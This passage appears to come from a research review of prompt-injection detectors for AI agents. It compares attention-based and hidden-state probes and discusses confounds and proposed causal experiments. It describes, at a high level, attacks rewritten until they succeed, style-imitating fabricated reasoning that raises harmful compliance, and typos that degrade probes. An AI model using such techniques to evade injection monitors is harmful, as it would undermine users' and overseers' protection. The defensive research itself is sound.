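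Gupta and Tembey suggest that each detector's pattern reflects what it learned to detect, but these two probes were meant to detect nearly the same thing. The exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo sessions and read layer 18 of Qwen and layer 10 of Gemma, while PIShield was trained on single prompts and read layer 24 of Qwen and layer 20 of Gemma. Training both probes on the same data and at every layer would show which difference matters.

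A probe trained on whether an injection is present may also partly capture whether the injection influences the model. To interpret their probes, Dong and colleagues inserted a question with two possible answers, such as whether a tool result contained malicious instructions, at the start of a model's reasoning and measured how strongly the model favoured each answer. They then checked which of 128 statements best matched the probe's scores. In the three models that followed the fewest attacks, including Gemma-4-31B, the best match was a statement about injected instructions influencing the model's next action. The general statement that a risk of prompt injection was present was not the best match in any of the eight models.

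Their results also suggest that recognising an injection doesn't reliably lead a model to resist it. They had a language model rewrite injections until the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, and the exposure probes still detected these attacks with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. They also examined 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had been exposed to an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47.0% of these steps, the model's written reasoning recognised the risk, but its next action did nothing to counter it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk.

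A presence signal can still be useful if it triggers a milder response than refusal. When the exposure probe's score passed a threshold, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short passage warning against injected instructions. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of a set of difficult AgentDojo attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%, while the share of harmless tasks the model completed rose slightly, from 65.6% to 69.1%. Adding the passage at every step stopped about as many attacks, but the model completed only 54.3% of harmless tasks.

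The role probes provide stronger evidence that a hidden state can track whether an injection succeeds. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by tags. When they put real user messages inside tool tags, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models. They also inserted one fixed command into web pages with 212 different framings, some of which said the text came from the user. The command succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

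In a second experiment, they added fabricated reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, to harmful requests. Rewriting that reasoning in a different style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. It also lowered the average probability that the role probe gave to "the model's own reasoning" from 79% to 29%. Because the argument stayed the same, this is good evidence that style affects compliance. It doesn't prove that the change in the measured state caused the change in behaviour, since a new style alters many other things in the model.

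These findings are compatible with the evidence from attention. If the model represents a planted sentence as a user's request, the QK circuits of later heads may direct more attention to it. In that case, both the representation and the attention would predict whether the injection succeeds.

A fairer comparison of hidden states and attention would use probes trained on the same success labels. Dong and colleagues trained hidden-state probes to predict success in Qwen3-8B, with AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891. The breach probe's AUROC of 0.953 is higher, but it was measured on different tasks and attacks, so it doesn't show that attention predicts success better.

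### How the attacks were chosen

Some of the pattern in the five-method comparison could come from how Gupta and Tembey built their test. They replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that succeeded, all of which added text presenting the planted instruction as authoritative. On Gemma, these replacements made up 41% of the successful attacks, so a detector that responded to the added text would seem good at detecting success. On Qwen they made up only 7%, yet Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large, so the replacements can't explain most of that advantage.

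Every prompt also explicitly labelled the task and the external content, which real agents' inputs may not do. Several methods were tested outside their usual conditions. PIShield normally receives only the external data, but here it received the whole prompt, including the user's instruction. The exposure probe was trained on multi-step agent sessions but here scored single prompts. The results therefore compare adapted versions of these methods, and the originals might rank differently.

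The success labels may miss attacks like the one in the email example. One of the two judgments began with whether the user's task could explain the answer. If a planted sentence made the assistant leave out the price increase, the omission could pass as ordinary summarising, and the attack might be labelled a failure. A detector that correctly measured the sentence's influence would then seem to have flagged a failed attack.

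### Length, wording and familiar data

A probe can also detect injections for reasons that have little to do with whether they are present or take effect. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on recorded web-browsing sessions. They added banners with malicious instructions to screenshots and trained a linear probe to detect them. Then they tested the probe on other banners with the same position, size and colour.

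| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC for the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish a malicious instruction from scrambled text. It was somewhat better at distinguishing malicious instructions from harmless ones, so it may have detected some meaning, but the researchers had written only five harmless instructions.

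For injections in text the agent reads, the probe's AUROC was 0.705 on web page content and 0.771 on tool results. A classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000 on both because every injection made the prompt longer. When Li and colleagues compared malicious text with harmless text of similar length, the probes scored 0.355 and 0.362, meaning they tended to rank the harmless text as more suspicious. The study covers one model, and the test set had only 20 sessions.

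Dong and colleagues reply that such shortcuts arise partly because training sets are small. With few examples, their probe for Qwen3-8B also fitted the training data much better than new kinds of attack. The gap narrowed as they added examples, and the probe eventually reached an AUROC of 0.965 on two other benchmarks. This makes simple memorisation less likely, but the probe could still be relying on a cue that all these benchmarks share, such as the extra length of an injected text.

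Larger collections can introduce a different shortcut, in which the classifier recognises the dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states for 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless text. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Since several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right.

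Small changes in spelling can affect a probe that reads one position. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi) added about three ordinary typos to each message. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, an injection probe's detection rate fell by 12.0 percentage points, although the typos hardly changed the model's responses. The disturbance mostly faded within about ten tokens. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the state there reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

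These studies examine hidden states, but detectors that use attention can also rely on shortcuts. Zou and colleagues found that Attention Tracker raised false alarms on 98% and 99% of the documents in two collections of long, harmless documents. If successful and failed attacks differ in length, that difference could account for some of Attention Tracker's advantage in the five-method comparison.

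### The missing experiment

All of the comparisons so far are correlations between a score and an outcome, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that attention causes compliance. It reports that texts written to get a model to comply with a harmful request consistently drew the model's attention, but did so equally whether or not the model complied. Switching off carefully selected attention heads did reduce compliance, so those heads mattered even though the overall shift in attention did not predict the outcome.

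Other researchers have intervened on hidden states. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) patches the last position of a complying run with the average state from runs in which the model resisted, then counts how often the model stops complying. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) also patches the last input position, and measures which tool the model would choose next. Such experiments can show that a state controls the decision, but not how information from the planted text reached that state.

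A direct test is to block attention to the planted text. *IterInject* (2026) reports that blocking it in a band of middle-to-late layers of Qwen3.5-27B reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, while blocking it in earlier layers reversed 4 and in later layers 3. These numbers are small, and the experiment did not match successful and failed attacks for length or wording.

A fuller experiment would begin with pairs of nearly identical prompts that lead to different outcomes. Researchers could keep the email and the planted sentence fixed and strengthen only the trusted instruction. Qin and colleagues found that this can make successful attacks fail. Each email would also need a version that replaces the planted sentence with a harmless instruction of the same length, so that neither length nor the presence of an instruction could distinguish the groups.

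The researchers would record every detector's score before the model answers. They would then run the model again with attention to the planted sentence blocked, and measure how much the answer moves away from what the attacker wanted. Blocking attention to the harmless instruction instead would show how much the blocking itself disturbs the model.

If attention scores measure influence, they should predict the size of this change better than presence scores do. To separate the direct route from relayed ones, researchers would need to apply the block in two ways, once to the last position only and once to every later position. For the email, they would compare how much more likely each version makes the missing sentence about the price increase.
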